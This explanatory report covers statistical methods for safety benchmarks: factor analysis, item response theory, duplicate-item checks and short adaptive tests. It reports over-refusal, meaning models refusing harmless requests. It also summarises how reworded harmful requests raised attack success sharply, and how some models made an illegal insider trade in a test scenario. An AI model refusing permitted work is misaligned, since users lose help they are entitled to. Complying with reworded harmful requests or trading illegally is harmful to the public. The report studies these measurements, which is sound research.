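Their results suggest that a prompt's subject may be a poor guide to how much responses overlap. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, from biology to economics, but the 14 subject scores have an effective dimensionality of only 1.1. By contrast, in the programming test BigCodeBench, a sample of 100 tasks that all used the same software library had an effective dimensionality of about 18, almost as high as a sample spread across seven libraries (about 19). The overlap between two tasks' libraries had a correlation of just 0.06 with the overlap between their results. However, these benchmarks test ability, and a model can refuse a request it is able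 to answer, so safety tests need their own data.

### Eight safety benchmarks

The most detailed data come from *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), who ran 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with one response per prompt. They removed items that had no answers, that all models passed or that all models failed, which left 5,067. They then used item response theory to turn each model's responses on a benchmark into an *ability*, its estimated position on that benchmark's scale. Their analysis of how the benchmarks relate used the 134 models that had a valid verdict on every item.

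That analysis used *factor analysis*, which tries to explain the correlations among many scores by a few hidden properties called factors. It treats the ability of model $m$ on benchmark $k$ as a weighted sum:

$$\theta_{mk}=\lambda_{k1}f_{m1}+\lambda_{k2}f_{m2}+\dots+\varepsilon_{mk}$$

where $f_{m1}$ is the model's position on the first factor, the *loading* $\lambda_{k1}$ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor, and $\varepsilon_{mk}$ is whatever the factors leave unexplained. A computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations.

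One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. Adding factors always improves the fit, so the researcher has to decide when to stop. Two factors scored 0.88 on a standard fit index, below the usual minimum of 0.95, while three scored 0.97. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore chose three and named each after the benchmarks that loaded on it.

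| Benchmark | Main aim | Judge | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
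| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String match | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling risky health requests | String match | Contextual harm |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Text-similarity score | Truthfulness |

The third factor is less certain than the other two. A comparison with random data supported three factors by one method and two by another. Another analysis skipped the benchmark-level abilities and used individual items. In it, adding a second dimension improved the log-likelihood on models held out of the fit by 14,718 units, while a third added 6,794 and a fourth only 2,286. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only the finding of at least two factors robust. The sample of models is also less varied than its size suggests, since 36 of the original 192 came from Alibaba's Qwen family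 and related models may behave alike.

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, so ability on one predicts 79% of the variance on the other. Some of this correlation may come from shared prompts, because SORRY-Bench is derived from AdvBench and HarmBench. Both benchmarks correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77). Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often, a fault known as *over-refusal*. Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) but a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm.

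In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models and also found, independently, that models with better refusal scores tend to have worse over-refusal scores. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted individual results first from one shared ability and then from a separate ability for each benchmark. Using separate abilities improved the predictions most when a refusal benchmark was paired with an over-refusal benchmark.

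The close match between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is not typical. Desai and colleagues found that correlations between refusal benchmarks varied widely and were often near or below zero. Among the agent benchmarks in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the median correlation was 0.22. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 models on four benchmarks and found that the rankings agreed no more than random orders would. Even HarmBench alone may measure several things. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that a single dimension did not adequately describe HarmBench results for the models on the HELM Safety leaderboard. Two safety benchmarks with different prompts may therefore be nearly interchangeable or almost unrelated.

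### What happens to an average safety score

A plain average works badly when its parts pull in opposite directions. Sha and Zhao prove that if two scores have a correlation of $\rho$, then no weighted average of them (with positive weights) can have a correlation above

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

with both. For HarmBench and SORRY-Bench this ceiling is 0.97, so averaging them loses almost nothing. For either of them and OR-Bench-Hard, the ceiling is between 0.34 and 0.41. An average of refusal and over-refusal scores is thus a poor measure of both.

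Adding a redundant benchmark makes this worse. Suppose a tester puts HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard on the same scale and gives each a third of the weight. Given the correlations above, the average will correlate at 0.8 to 0.9 with the two refusal benchmarks and at about −0.3 with OR-Bench-Hard. Models that are better at answering harmless requests will tend to score lower overall, even though the tester included OR-Bench-Hard to reward that ability. An average of just HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard would have correlated equally with both.

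Fonseca Rivera and colleagues object to plain averages for the same reason, since a model can raise its average simply by refusing more of everything. They recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score. This seems right, because correlations can't determine how many refusals of harmless requests are worth tolerating to prevent one harmful answer. That is a value judgement.

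Redundant benchmarks can change rankings even when none of them conflict. In *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) studied 12 tests of how well models understand physical space, such as where a robot could put down an object. Two pairs of tests had correlations above 0.85, and merging each pair into one score moved 22 of the 51 models by three or more places in the ranking by overall average. No safety study in this report gives an equivalent figure, but a safety average that includes several similar refusal benchmarks has the same weakness.

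Navasardyan and Davtyan also measure what one more benchmark adds. They predict its scores from the benchmarks already chosen and take the share of variance left unexplained, $1-R^2$. One benchmark separated models more sharply than all but one other, but they picked it only fifth because a similar benchmark they had already chosen predicted most of its scores. They acknowledge that an unreliable benchmark can seem to add a lot, because random noise is also unpredictable.

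### Judges as a possible cause of the factors

AdvBench consists of blunt harmful requests, much like HarmBench, but in the factor analysis it shares a factor with Health-ORSC, a set of health questions, and not with HarmBench. AdvBench and Health-ORSC use the same judging method, string matching, which searches responses for set phrases.

This kind of judge would give good scores to a model that refuses with a stock phrase such as "I cannot help with that" and bad scores to one that refuses in its own words, however safe its answers are. If Health-ORSC also rewards refusals, as its positive correlation with AdvBench suggests, the shared judge may explain part of the 0.58 correlation between the two benchmarks. This is an inference, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't discuss the possibility.

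All eight benchmarks follow this pattern. The four with language models as judges share one factor, the two with string matching share another, and the remaining two, which use a classifier and a text-similarity score, share the third. Randomly sorting the benchmarks into groups of four, two and two would match the judges this well one time in 210. That figure overstates the evidence, because the pattern was not predicted in advance and a classifier and a text-similarity score are not really the same kind of judge. Subject matter could also explain the largest group, since three of its benchmarks test refusal and the fourth tests the opposite.

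Other research makes it plausible that the judge has an effect. Desai and colleagues tested whether benchmarks correlate more when they share a subject or when they share a scoring format. When they compared three formats (multiple choice, free text with exact matching, and free text with a language model as judge), both subject and format had an effect, but the effect of format was twice as large. When they grouped benchmarks only by whether a language model was the judge, sharing a judge type strongly predicted a higher correlation, and sharing a subject no longer did.

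Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated prompts from judges more directly. They took 13 models' responses to the prompts of five safety benchmarks and scored the same responses with each benchmark's method. Changing the scoring method typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts (a standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099). The difference held for eight of the 13 models, and the researchers call it suggestive because the sample is small. It is also less relevant to the factors than it may seem, because a judge that is equally harsh on every model raises all the failure rates without changing how the models rank.

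A good way to test whether the third factor, contextual harm, mostly reflects string matching would be to rescore the 134 models' existing AdvBench responses with HarmBench's judge and repeat the factor analysis. If AdvBench then loaded on the same factor as HarmBench, string matching would explain most of the contextual-harm factor. Until somebody does this, the factor is weak evidence that AdvBench tests anything HarmBench doesn't.

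### Different prompts inside one benchmark

A benchmark's total score can also hide prompts that measure different things. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, is a method for finding them that fits several hidden abilities to the results on individual prompts, without using information about what each benchmark is supposed to measure. With 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, it found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning.

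One of the benchmarks, WildJailbreak, contains both harmful jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts that test for over-refusal. Results on the harmful prompts mostly followed the safety dimension, while results on the harmless ones were more closely tied to general reasoning. Only 250 of the 2,250 prompts are harmless, so they have little influence on the overall score, which had a correlation of 0.90 with safety (ignoring the sign, which is arbitrary for a hidden dimension) and only 0.14 with reasoning. A tester who sees only the overall score will learn very little about over-refusal.

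HarmBench has a similar split. Its requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, were much less related to safety than its other prompts. One plausible reason is that a model that can't reproduce the lyrics will pass without refusing anything.

Ai2 and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues seem to disagree about over-refusal. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' eight-benchmark analysis, over-refusal is the opposite end of refusal strictness, whereas in Ai2's BenchMIRT, the harmless prompts lean towards a separate dimension. The choice of benchmarks could explain this. Six of Ai2's 16 benchmarks test reasoning, which gave the harmless prompts a reasoning dimension to align with, while the other study had no reasoning benchmarks. Strictness and reasoning could plausibly both play a part, since a model may refuse a harmless request because it is strict or because it misunderstood the request. Ai2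 warns that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions, and that all its models date from March 2025 or earlier.

### Similar requests with different results

Rewording a request can also change the results. Golchin and Wetter found that rewording AdvBench's requests raised the mean attack success rate across ten models from 3.86% to 87.54%.

A correlation could easily miss a change this large. If almost every model refuses the original request and almost every model complies with the new version, each prompt's results are nearly constant across models, so neither prompt helps much in ranking them. But the change in wording moves the estimated failure rate from near zero to near 100%. A developer looking for unknown failures would also learn far more from the new version, even though the underlying request is the same.

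Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* examines a single request in more detail. Aithos took a published scenario in which a model can make an illegal insider trade, wrote 200 other versions with the same meaning, and ran each one 100 times per model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every version. Llama 3.3 made the trade in more than 85% of runs with the published wording, but almost never with much shorter versions. Qwen 3 made it in about 31% of runs with the published wording, but almost never when the prompt was much shorter or much longer.

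Aithos suspects that Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 had seen the published prompt in training, but the evidence is thin. Qwen 3 failed about as often on new versions of similar length, and some models whose training data predates the prompt also did worst near the published version. The result comes from one scenario, so it can't show how common such differences are. But it does show that rewording a request can change whether it reveals a difference between models. Llama 3.3 looks far less safe than Claude Sonnet 4 with the published wording, but almost equally safe with a much shorter one.

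Neither kind of overlap therefore implies the other. Wang and colleagues discard a prompt if either its text redundancy or its ranking redundancy with an earlier prompt exceeds a threshold. This is reasonable for predicting a model's full score from fewer questions. In a red-teaming collection, the same rule could delete a rewording that gets past a model's refusals because its text resembles the original, or delete the only harassment prompt because its results on the models tested so far resemble those of a phishing prompt. Deleting a prompt only when both its wording and its results overlap with another's would avoid both mistakes, but the test would be longer.

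## How does item response theory estimate what one more prompt adds?

Item response theory (IRT) measures how much each prompt improves the precision of a model's estimated position on a scale, so it is meant for ranking models, not for estimating failure rates or finding new failures. It can show how much weaker a test becomes when a tester drops a prompt, whereas correlations show only that two prompts overlap.

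### From exams to language models

Most exam scores are a count of right answers. This works when everyone answers the same questions, but not when people take different exams, since 70% on an easy exam may be a worse result than 60% on a hard one. In 1960 Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, proposed a model that estimates a person's ability and a question's difficulty separately. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick developed the approach into a general theory of testing in 1968. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) trace this history in *Item Response Theory* and note that international school comparisons such as PISA now rely on IRT.

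Safety researchers treat models as the people sitting the exam, prompts as the questions and safe responses as the right answers. Most use the two-parameter model, which also dates from 1968:

$$P(x_{mj}=1)=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m-b_j)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that model $m$, with ability $\theta_m$, responds safely to item $j$. The item's difficulty $b_j$ is the ability at which a safe and an unsafe response are equally likely, and its discrimination $a_j$ is how sharply the probability changes around that point.

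Suppose an item has a difficulty of 1, so that a model with an ability of 1 passes it half the time. If the discrimination is 2, a model with an ability of 2 passes 88% of the time and a model with an ability of 0 passes 12% of the time. If the discrimination is 0.5, those rates are 62% and 38%, so a single response does little to tell the two models apart.

A prompt's difficulty here depends on how models respond to it, so a short, blunt request is difficult if even fairly safe models comply with it, and an elaborate jailbreak is easy if nearly all of them refuse. The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers usually assume that abilities average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that an item's difficulty and discrimination are relative to the models tested.

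$P$ can be interpreted as the share of models with a given ability that would respond safely, so it is meaningful to speak of probability even though each model answers each prompt only once.

### Fitting the model to a response matrix

Researchers start with only the ones and zeros in the response matrix. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make those results most probable, which means maximising the likelihood

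$$L=\prod_{m}\prod_{j}P_{mj}^{\,x_{mj}}(1-P_{mj})^{1-x_{mj}}$$

One method adjusts the abilities while holding the items fixed, then adjusts the items while holding the abilities fixed, and repeats until the values settle. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a common alternative. They assumed that abilities follow a bell curve, fitted the items by averaging over that curve, and then estimated each model's ability.

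Estimation can fail, as in the earlier example with six prompts and four models. Every model passes P1, so the likelihood keeps rising as P1's difficulty falls towards minus infinity. The two safest models pass P2 and the other two fail it, so its best-fitting curve is a vertical step with infinite discrimination. Researchers therefore discard items on which all models agree and add *priors*, which are starting assumptions that make extreme values unlikely. Estimates based on a few dozen models can still be unstable.

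Once the item values are fixed, a model's estimated ability depends on its responses only through the weighted sum $\sum_j a_jx_{mj}$. A pass on an item with a discrimination of 2 counts four times as much as a pass on an item with a discrimination of 0.5. These weights come from the data and don't reflect how serious a harm is, so a prompt about nerve agents may count for very little if it separates models poorly.

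When every model answers every item in a benchmark, the weights hardly change how the models rank. Spagliardi and colleagues found a rank correlation of at least 0.97 between ability and the plain safety score on all six of their benchmarks. IRT is more useful when models answer only some of the items, because it can place the models on one scale even if they answered different items.

### Why two parameters?

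Rasch's original model, the one-parameter version, gives every item the same discrimination. Stanford AIMS Lab emphasises the advantage that the count of passes then contains all the information the responses give about ability. But the model also makes any two items of equal difficulty equally valuable, which would defeat the purpose of looking for the most informative prompts.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the versions on eight safety benchmarks. A likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would, rejected equal discrimination on all eight. AIC, a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity, also favoured unequal discrimination on all eight. BIC, which penalises complexity more heavily, favoured the one-parameter version on seven. The researchers attribute the BIC result to the size of its penalty and note that fitted discriminations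 vary about tenfold within each benchmark.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are probably right that items differ in discrimination, but the evidence is weaker than their unanimous test result suggests. The two-parameter version adds between 200 and 1,300 discrimination parameters per benchmark, estimated from about 170 models, and the test was designed for samples much larger than the number of parameters. Some of the tenfold spread in estimated discrimination must also be noise. A better check would compare how well each version predicts the responses of models left out of the fit. They did this to choose the number of abilities, but not the number of item parameters.

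The three-parameter version adds a floor $c_j$, below which the chance of passing never falls:

$$P(x_{mj}=1)=c_j+(1-c_j)\,\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m-b_j)\big)$$

In exams, the third parameter, a floor, allows for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, but most safety prompts ask for free text, which leaves little to guess. The floor improved AIC on only one of the eight benchmarks, HarmBench, where Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that a lenient judge may pass some unsafe responses. A fourth parameter, a ceiling below 100%, never helped. On several benchmarks the four-parameter model fit worse than the three-parameter model. The larger model includes the smaller one, so its best fit cannot be worse, and the search for the best values must have failed.

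The floor may matter more for multiple-choice tests. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used results from more than 3,000 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. The three-parameter version, which includes this floor, consistently did better on TruthfulQA but not on all the others.

### Fisher information

A response is informative if its probability depends strongly on ability. To measure this, take the logarithm of the probability of the observed response and ask how fast it changes as $\theta$ changes. For the two-parameter model, the slope is

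$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log P(x_j\mid\theta)=a_j(x_j-P_j)$$

A steep slope means that the response strongly favours some abilities over others. The slope averages zero, because passes push the estimate up and failures push it down. *Fisher information* is the average of its square. Since a pass/fail result has a variance of $P(1-P)$,

$$I_j(\theta)=a_j^2\,P_j(1-P_j)$$

The second factor peaks at 0.25 when the model is equally likely to pass or fail, and is close to zero when the result is almost certain. Because discrimination is squared, doubling it quadruples the information for a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty.

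| Item | $a$ | $b$ | Chance that a model at $\theta=1$ passes | Information at $\theta=1$ | Information at $\theta=-2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, difficulty 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Sharp, difficulty −2 | 2 | −2 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Blunt, difficulty 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.06 | 0.04 |

For a model at $\theta=1$, it would take 16 of the blunt items, or about 100 of the easy ones, to provide as much information as the sharp item with a difficulty of 1. But the easy item is the most informative of the three for a much less safe model at $\theta=-2$. No single number can therefore describe a prompt's value for every model, which is why adaptive tests choose different prompts for different models.

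Information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is approximately

$$\text{SE}(\hat\theta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j I_j(\theta)}}$$

The same prompt reduces the standard error less as the test gets longer. If the prompts already used have a total information of 4, adding one with information 1.0 cuts the standard error from 0.500 to 0.447. If the total is 25, the same prompt cuts it only from 0.200 to 0.196. Halving the error from 0.5 to 0.25 takes 12 such prompts, and halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 takes 75.

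This links Fisher information to marginal information. If the remaining uncertainty about a model's ability follows a bell curve, an item reduces it by about

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{I_{\text{before}}+I_j}{I_{\text{before}}}\ \text{bits}$$

The item worth 1.0 contributes 0.16 bits in the first case and 0.03 in the second. Whether 0.03 bits justifies another run depends on how close the models are in ability. With standard errors of 0.2, two models whose abilities differ by 0.3 are hard to rank, while two that differ by 2 are already easy to rank.

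### When one item copies another

Adding up the information is valid only under *local independence*. This assumption means that, among models of the same ability, the result on one item says nothing about the result on another:

$$P(x_{m1},\dots,x_{mN}\mid\theta_m)=\prod_{j}P(x_{mj}\mid\theta_m)$$

Results on different prompts can correlate across the whole sample because safer models pass more prompts of every kind. *Critical Values for Yen's Q3* (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017) explains that items should correlate only through the ability that the test measures. One violation it describes is asking essentially the same question twice in slightly different words, which is common in red-teaming collections.

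An exact copy is the extreme case. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran the same prompts on the same models again, the verdict changed on a median of only 2.8% of items from Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark with a classifier as judge. There a copy almost always repeats the original's verdict. (On TruthfulQA, which uses a text-similarity score, 25% of verdicts changed, so a copy would at least average out some noise.)

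The formula does not account for this. A copy has the same difficulty and discrimination as the original, so it has the same information. In the example with a total of 4, the original raises the total to 5 and the copy raises it to 6, for a reported standard error of 0.408. If the copy always gives the same verdict as the original, the true error is still 0.447. With nine copies instead of one, the reported error would be 0.267 and the true error would still be 0.447.

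A rule that picks the most informative items may therefore choose both, since the copy appears next to the original in a list sorted by information. An adaptive test re-estimates ability after each response, but this helps very little. Suppose a model with an estimated ability of 1 passes an item with $a=2$ and $b=1$, again with a prior total of 4. The estimate rises to about 1.2, where the copy still has an information value of 0.96. If the test then uses the copy and the model passes again, the estimate rises by another 0.14 without any new evidence.

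Copies can also distort the fit. The IRT model can explain their agreement only through ability, so it tends to treat whatever they share as part of the ability being measured and to give them high discriminations. In the six-prompt example, P2, P3 and P4 split the AI models identically and would look like the three best items in the test. Winsteps' *Table 23.99 Largest residual correlations for items*, a manual page for testing software, similarly warns that strongly dependent items may look like the "best" ones even though only one is needed.

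The TOEFL, an English exam, asks several questions about each reading passage or recording. Wainer and Wang (2001), in *Using a New Statistical Model for Testlets to Score TOEFL*, analysed 86 such groups of questions. Ignoring the dependence between questions in the same group left the difficulty estimates about right but biased the discrimination estimates and substantially overstated the information. They point out that an adaptive test that stops at a target standard error could then end too early.

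### Finding dependent items

The usual check is *Q3*, which Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. For each model and item, the tester subtracts the predicted probability of a pass from the actual result. Q3 is the correlation between two items' leftovers across models:

$$d_{mj}=x_{mj}-P_{mj},\qquad Q_{3,ij}=\text{corr}(d_i,d_j)$$

The plain correlation $\phi$ between two prompts reflects both the ability that all the prompts measure and anything else the pair has in common. Q3 is meant to remove the effect of that ability. Two unrelated prompts may have a high $\phi$ because both separate safe models from unsafe ones, but their Q3 should be near zero, while a prompt and its copy should have a Q3 near 1.

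An item with a high Q3 can still be good. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017) describes an astronomy test in which two questions had a Q3 of 0.51 because the second built on the first. The researchers kept both and scored them together.

Many researchers treat Q3 values above 0.2 as too high, but Christensen and colleagues found published cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.7, often without justification. Their simulations of data with no dependence showed that the values expected by chance vary with the number of items and respondents, so no single cutoff suits every test. They recommend simulating independent data of the same size as the real data and using the resulting values as the benchmark. They also advise comparing each Q3 with the average for the test, since the calculation tends to push the values below zero.

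This advice matters more for AI than for exams, because the matrices have many items and few models. Spagliardi and colleagues had HarmBench results for 77 models. With that number, about 4% of unrelated pairs would exceed 0.2 by chance. HarmBench's 400 prompts form 79,800 pairs, so a cutoff of 0.2 would flag roughly 3,000 of them even if every item were independent. Exact copies would still stand out, but moderate dependence would be indistinguishable from chance.

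*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a more careful version, applied to the criteria that AI graders use to mark responses. It leaves out the two criteria being compared when it estimates ability, so they can't influence their own predictions. It then simulates independent data and sets the cutoff so that 5% of pairs would exceed it by chance. The same procedure would work on safety prompts.

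Li, Tang and colleagues have published the closest result to one on safety. They found that the share of pairs with a Q3 more than 0.2 above the average ranged from 0.2% on GSM8K (school maths problems) to 2.1% on TruthfulQA. With thousands of models in the data, chance explains almost none of these pairs. They conclude that local independence holds reasonably well and that the exceptions probably come from shared templates or topics.

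That may be too reassuring, because a small share of pairs can involve a lot of repetition, as with wording. If 2.1% of all pairs among TruthfulQA's 627 retained items are dependent, the average item has about 13 dependent partners. TruthfulQA is also one of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted, though they scored it differently.

### Correcting for dependence

The simplest remedy is to delete one item from each dependent pair. *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions* describes a plan to do this for any pair whose Q3 was more than 0.2 above the average, keeping the item that fitted the model better. Deletion suits exact copies, but it loses information when a reworded prompt sometimes gets a different response.

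A second option is to merge the items into one with several possible scores. For example, three versions of a request become a single item scored from 0 to 3 by how many the model handles safely. The merged item no longer records which versions the model failed.

Test designers can also keep the items separate and model the dependence. They call a group of related items a *testlet*, and give each model an extra term for each testlet. *Equating Testlet Based tests NEAT DESIGN* (2014) gives the two-parameter version, which Bradlow, Wainer and Wang introduced in 1999:

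$$P(x_{mj}=1)=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m-b_j-\gamma_{m,g(j)})\big)$$

Here $g(j)$ is the testlet that contains item $j$. For a safety test, $\gamma$ would represent a model's weakness on one request, separate from its general ability. The more $\gamma$ varies across models, the more the items in a testlet depend on one another.

AIR-Bench, with its reworded base prompts, is an obvious candidate. Suppose each version is worth 1.0 by the usual formula and $\gamma$ has a variance of 0.5. A rough calculation treats the $n$ versions as a noisy measurement of $\theta-\gamma$ and gives the group a total information of

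$$\frac{1}{0.5+1/n}$$

Three versions together are then worth 1.2 instead of 3, and no number of rewordings can be worth more than 2. The model still assumes that chance affects each version separately, so it suits rewordings better than exact copies.

Finally, testers can borrow *content constraints*, which exam designers use to stop an adaptive test from drawing too many questions from one topic. A red-teaming test could allow at most one prompt from each group of near-duplicates. The calculated information for the chosen prompts would then be more accurate, although prompts with different wording can still depend on one another.

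### Do the safety studies check?

Neither Spagliardi and colleagues nor Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report a Q3 check or fit a testlet model. Both constrain item selection, but for other purposes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fix how many items come from each benchmark, which doesn't prevent selecting two copies of an item from the same benchmark. One of Spagliardi and colleagues' methods takes items in turn from four levels of difficulty, so it can still select a copy when it returns to that level.

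Another of their methods comes closer by grouping items whose results correlate and keeping one representative from each group, so it would rarely choose both an item and its exact copy. But plain correlation can also group unrelated prompts that track the same ability. The method then weights each representative by the size of its group, which restores the influence of any copies on the score.

The omission matters because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted their model to all of AdvBench, Spagliardi and colleagues fitted theirs to all of AIR-Bench, and both collections contain many repeated requests. The standard errors from these fits are therefore likely to be too small.

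The rankings are better supported because both studies checked their short tests against full-benchmark scores for models left out of the fit, and this comparison doesn't depend on the standard errors. However, the full benchmarks contain the same near-duplicates, so a short test that overweights a heavily repeated request may agree with the full score partly because the full score overweights it too.

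### More than one ability

Dependence can also arise because the test measures something that the model leaves out. If a single ability has to explain both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, the harmless prompts may have correlated leftovers even though none repeats another. The multidimensional version of IRT gives each model several abilities and each item a discrimination for each of them:

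$$P(x_{mj}=1)=\sigma(d_j+a_{j1}\theta_{m1}+a_{j2}\theta_{m2}+\dots)$$

where $d_j$ sets how easy the item is overall. An item's value now depends on which abilities the test has already measured well. Suppose a test has gathered information of 25 on refusing harmful requests and only 1 on answering harmless ones, and that each new prompt bears on just one of these. Another refusal prompt worth 1.0 cuts the first standard error from 0.200 to 0.196. A harmless prompt worth 1.0 cuts the second from 1.00 to 0.71. A one-ability model would miss this difference. A second copy of the harmless prompt would still get full credit, though, so extra abilities don't replace a check for duplicates.

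A multidimensional model has many more unknowns to estimate than a model with a single ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' largest multidimensional fit had about 25,000 parameters for 134 models. Their separate fits for each benchmark amount to a simpler multidimensional model, in which every item measures only its own benchmark's ability. Researchers also have to interpret the abilities. Chen and colleagues explain that the axes representing them can be rotated without changing the fit, unless the researcher specifies in advance which items measure which ability.

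### Graded verdicts and repeated attempts

Many judges give more than two grades, for example full refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Spagliardi and colleagues counted a response as safe only if it got the highest safety grade, and as unsafe otherwise. They acknowledge that this loses information about severity.

The *graded response model*, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, keeps the grades. It gives an item one discrimination and a separate difficulty for each step up the scale:

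$$P(x_{mj}\ge k)=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m-b_{jk})\big)$$

Suppose an item has a discrimination of 2, a difficulty of 0 for getting at least the middle of three grades and a difficulty of 2 for getting the top one. For a model at $\theta=1$, scoring the response on all three grades gives information of 0.74, compared with 0.42 if only the top grade counts as a pass. The tester gets about three quarters more information from the same response, provided that the judge can reliably recognise partial compliance. Spagliardi and colleagues leave both graded and multidimensional models to future work.

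Testers who run a prompt several times can use the share of safe responses instead of a single verdict. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, extend the two-parameter model to handle such data. Ten attempts at one prompt usually provide less information than one attempt at each of ten unrelated prompts, because all ten share any weakness the model has on that request. Takayama and Shimizu account for this by treating all responses to an item as one cluster when they calculate the standard error of ability. They assume that different items are independent, and warn that dependent items violate this assumption. If a collection lists a prompt twice under different numbers, their method would treat the copies as two clusters and underestimate the standard error.

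## How few prompts can reproduce a full safety benchmark?

A few dozen prompts can often replace a benchmark of several thousand for ranking models, and in one case six were enough. Researchers usually judge a short test by its *rank agreement*, the Spearman correlation between the model orderings on the short and full tests, so this section mainly covers ranking. A short test that ranks models well can still give the wrong failure rate. It is also a poor way to look for new failures, because it leaves most of the prompts untried on each new model.

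### Adaptive tests

An *adaptive test* picks each prompt according to the model's responses so far. Examiners have long used such tests for people, and Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapted the method to language models. It needs *calibration*, which means fitting each item's difficulty and discrimination in advance from the responses of models already tested. The test then repeats four steps:

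1. Estimate the new model's ability, starting from 0.
2. Choose the unused item with the highest Fisher information at that ability.
3. Run the item and judge the response.
4. Update the estimate.

The ability estimate combines the responses with a prior that puts most models near 0. Suppose three items all have a discrimination of 2, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 0.5. At an ability of 0, the item with difficulty 0 is the most informative, so the test starts with it. If the model responds safely, its estimated ability rises to 0.52 and the standard error falls from 1.00 to 0.75. The item with difficulty 0.5 now provides information of 1.0, compared with 0.17 for the item with difficulty −1, so it comes next. If the model fails it, the estimate drops to 0.16, with a standard error of 0.59.

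Every model gets the same first item, and after that safer models get harder items. The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of items. Li, Tang and colleagues instead stop when the standard error falls below a chosen value, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. Hofmann and colleagues used the same kind of rule to test one model at different stages of its training. The test stopped after about 20 items early in training but took more than 80 midway through.

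Li, Tang and colleagues also pick at random from the five most informative items instead of always taking the top one, so that the test doesn't rely too heavily on one type of question. This may only delay the selection of a near-duplicate, because it stays near the top of the list.

### One short list for every model

A *static subset* is a fixed list of prompts that every model gets. It is simpler to run than an adaptive test. Spagliardi and colleagues compared several ways to choose one, using the results of models already tested.

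The most direct is *total Fisher information*, which adds up an item's information over all the calibration models and keeps the items with the highest totals:

$$I_j^{\text{total}}=\sum_m I_j(\theta_m)$$

This rule can fill the list with items that are mainly useful for measuring one group of models. Suppose items X and Y are each worth 1.0 for model A and 0.1 for model B, while item Z is worth 0.1 for A and 0.8 for B. The totals are 1.1, 1.1 and 0.9, so a two-item list would contain X and Y and measure B very poorly.

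*Greedy marginal Fisher information* avoids this by adding one item at a time. At each step it takes the item that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors, given the set $S$ already chosen:

$$\sum_m\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{j\in S}I_j(\theta_m)}}$$

In the example, the method also starts with X. Adding Y would bring the sum to 2.94, while adding Z would bring it to 2.01, so the method picks Z. A variant takes items in turn from four levels of difficulty so that the list covers the whole range.

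*Anchor Points*, described earlier, keeps one representative from each group of items with correlated results and weights it by the group's size. The original method used models' confidence in the correct answer, which developers of closed models don't reveal, so Spagliardi and colleagues used pass/fail results instead.

*DISCO* picks the items on which models disagree most. In the pass/fail version, an item that a share $q$ of the models pass gets the score

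$$H(q)=q\log\frac{1}{q}+(1-q)\log\frac{1}{1-q}$$

The score is highest when half of the models pass. Neither DISCO nor total Fisher information accounts for whether an item repeats one already chosen.

Spagliardi and colleagues used a random subset of items as the baseline. They scored it both by the share of safe responses and by estimated ability, to separate the effect of choosing items from the effect of scoring them.

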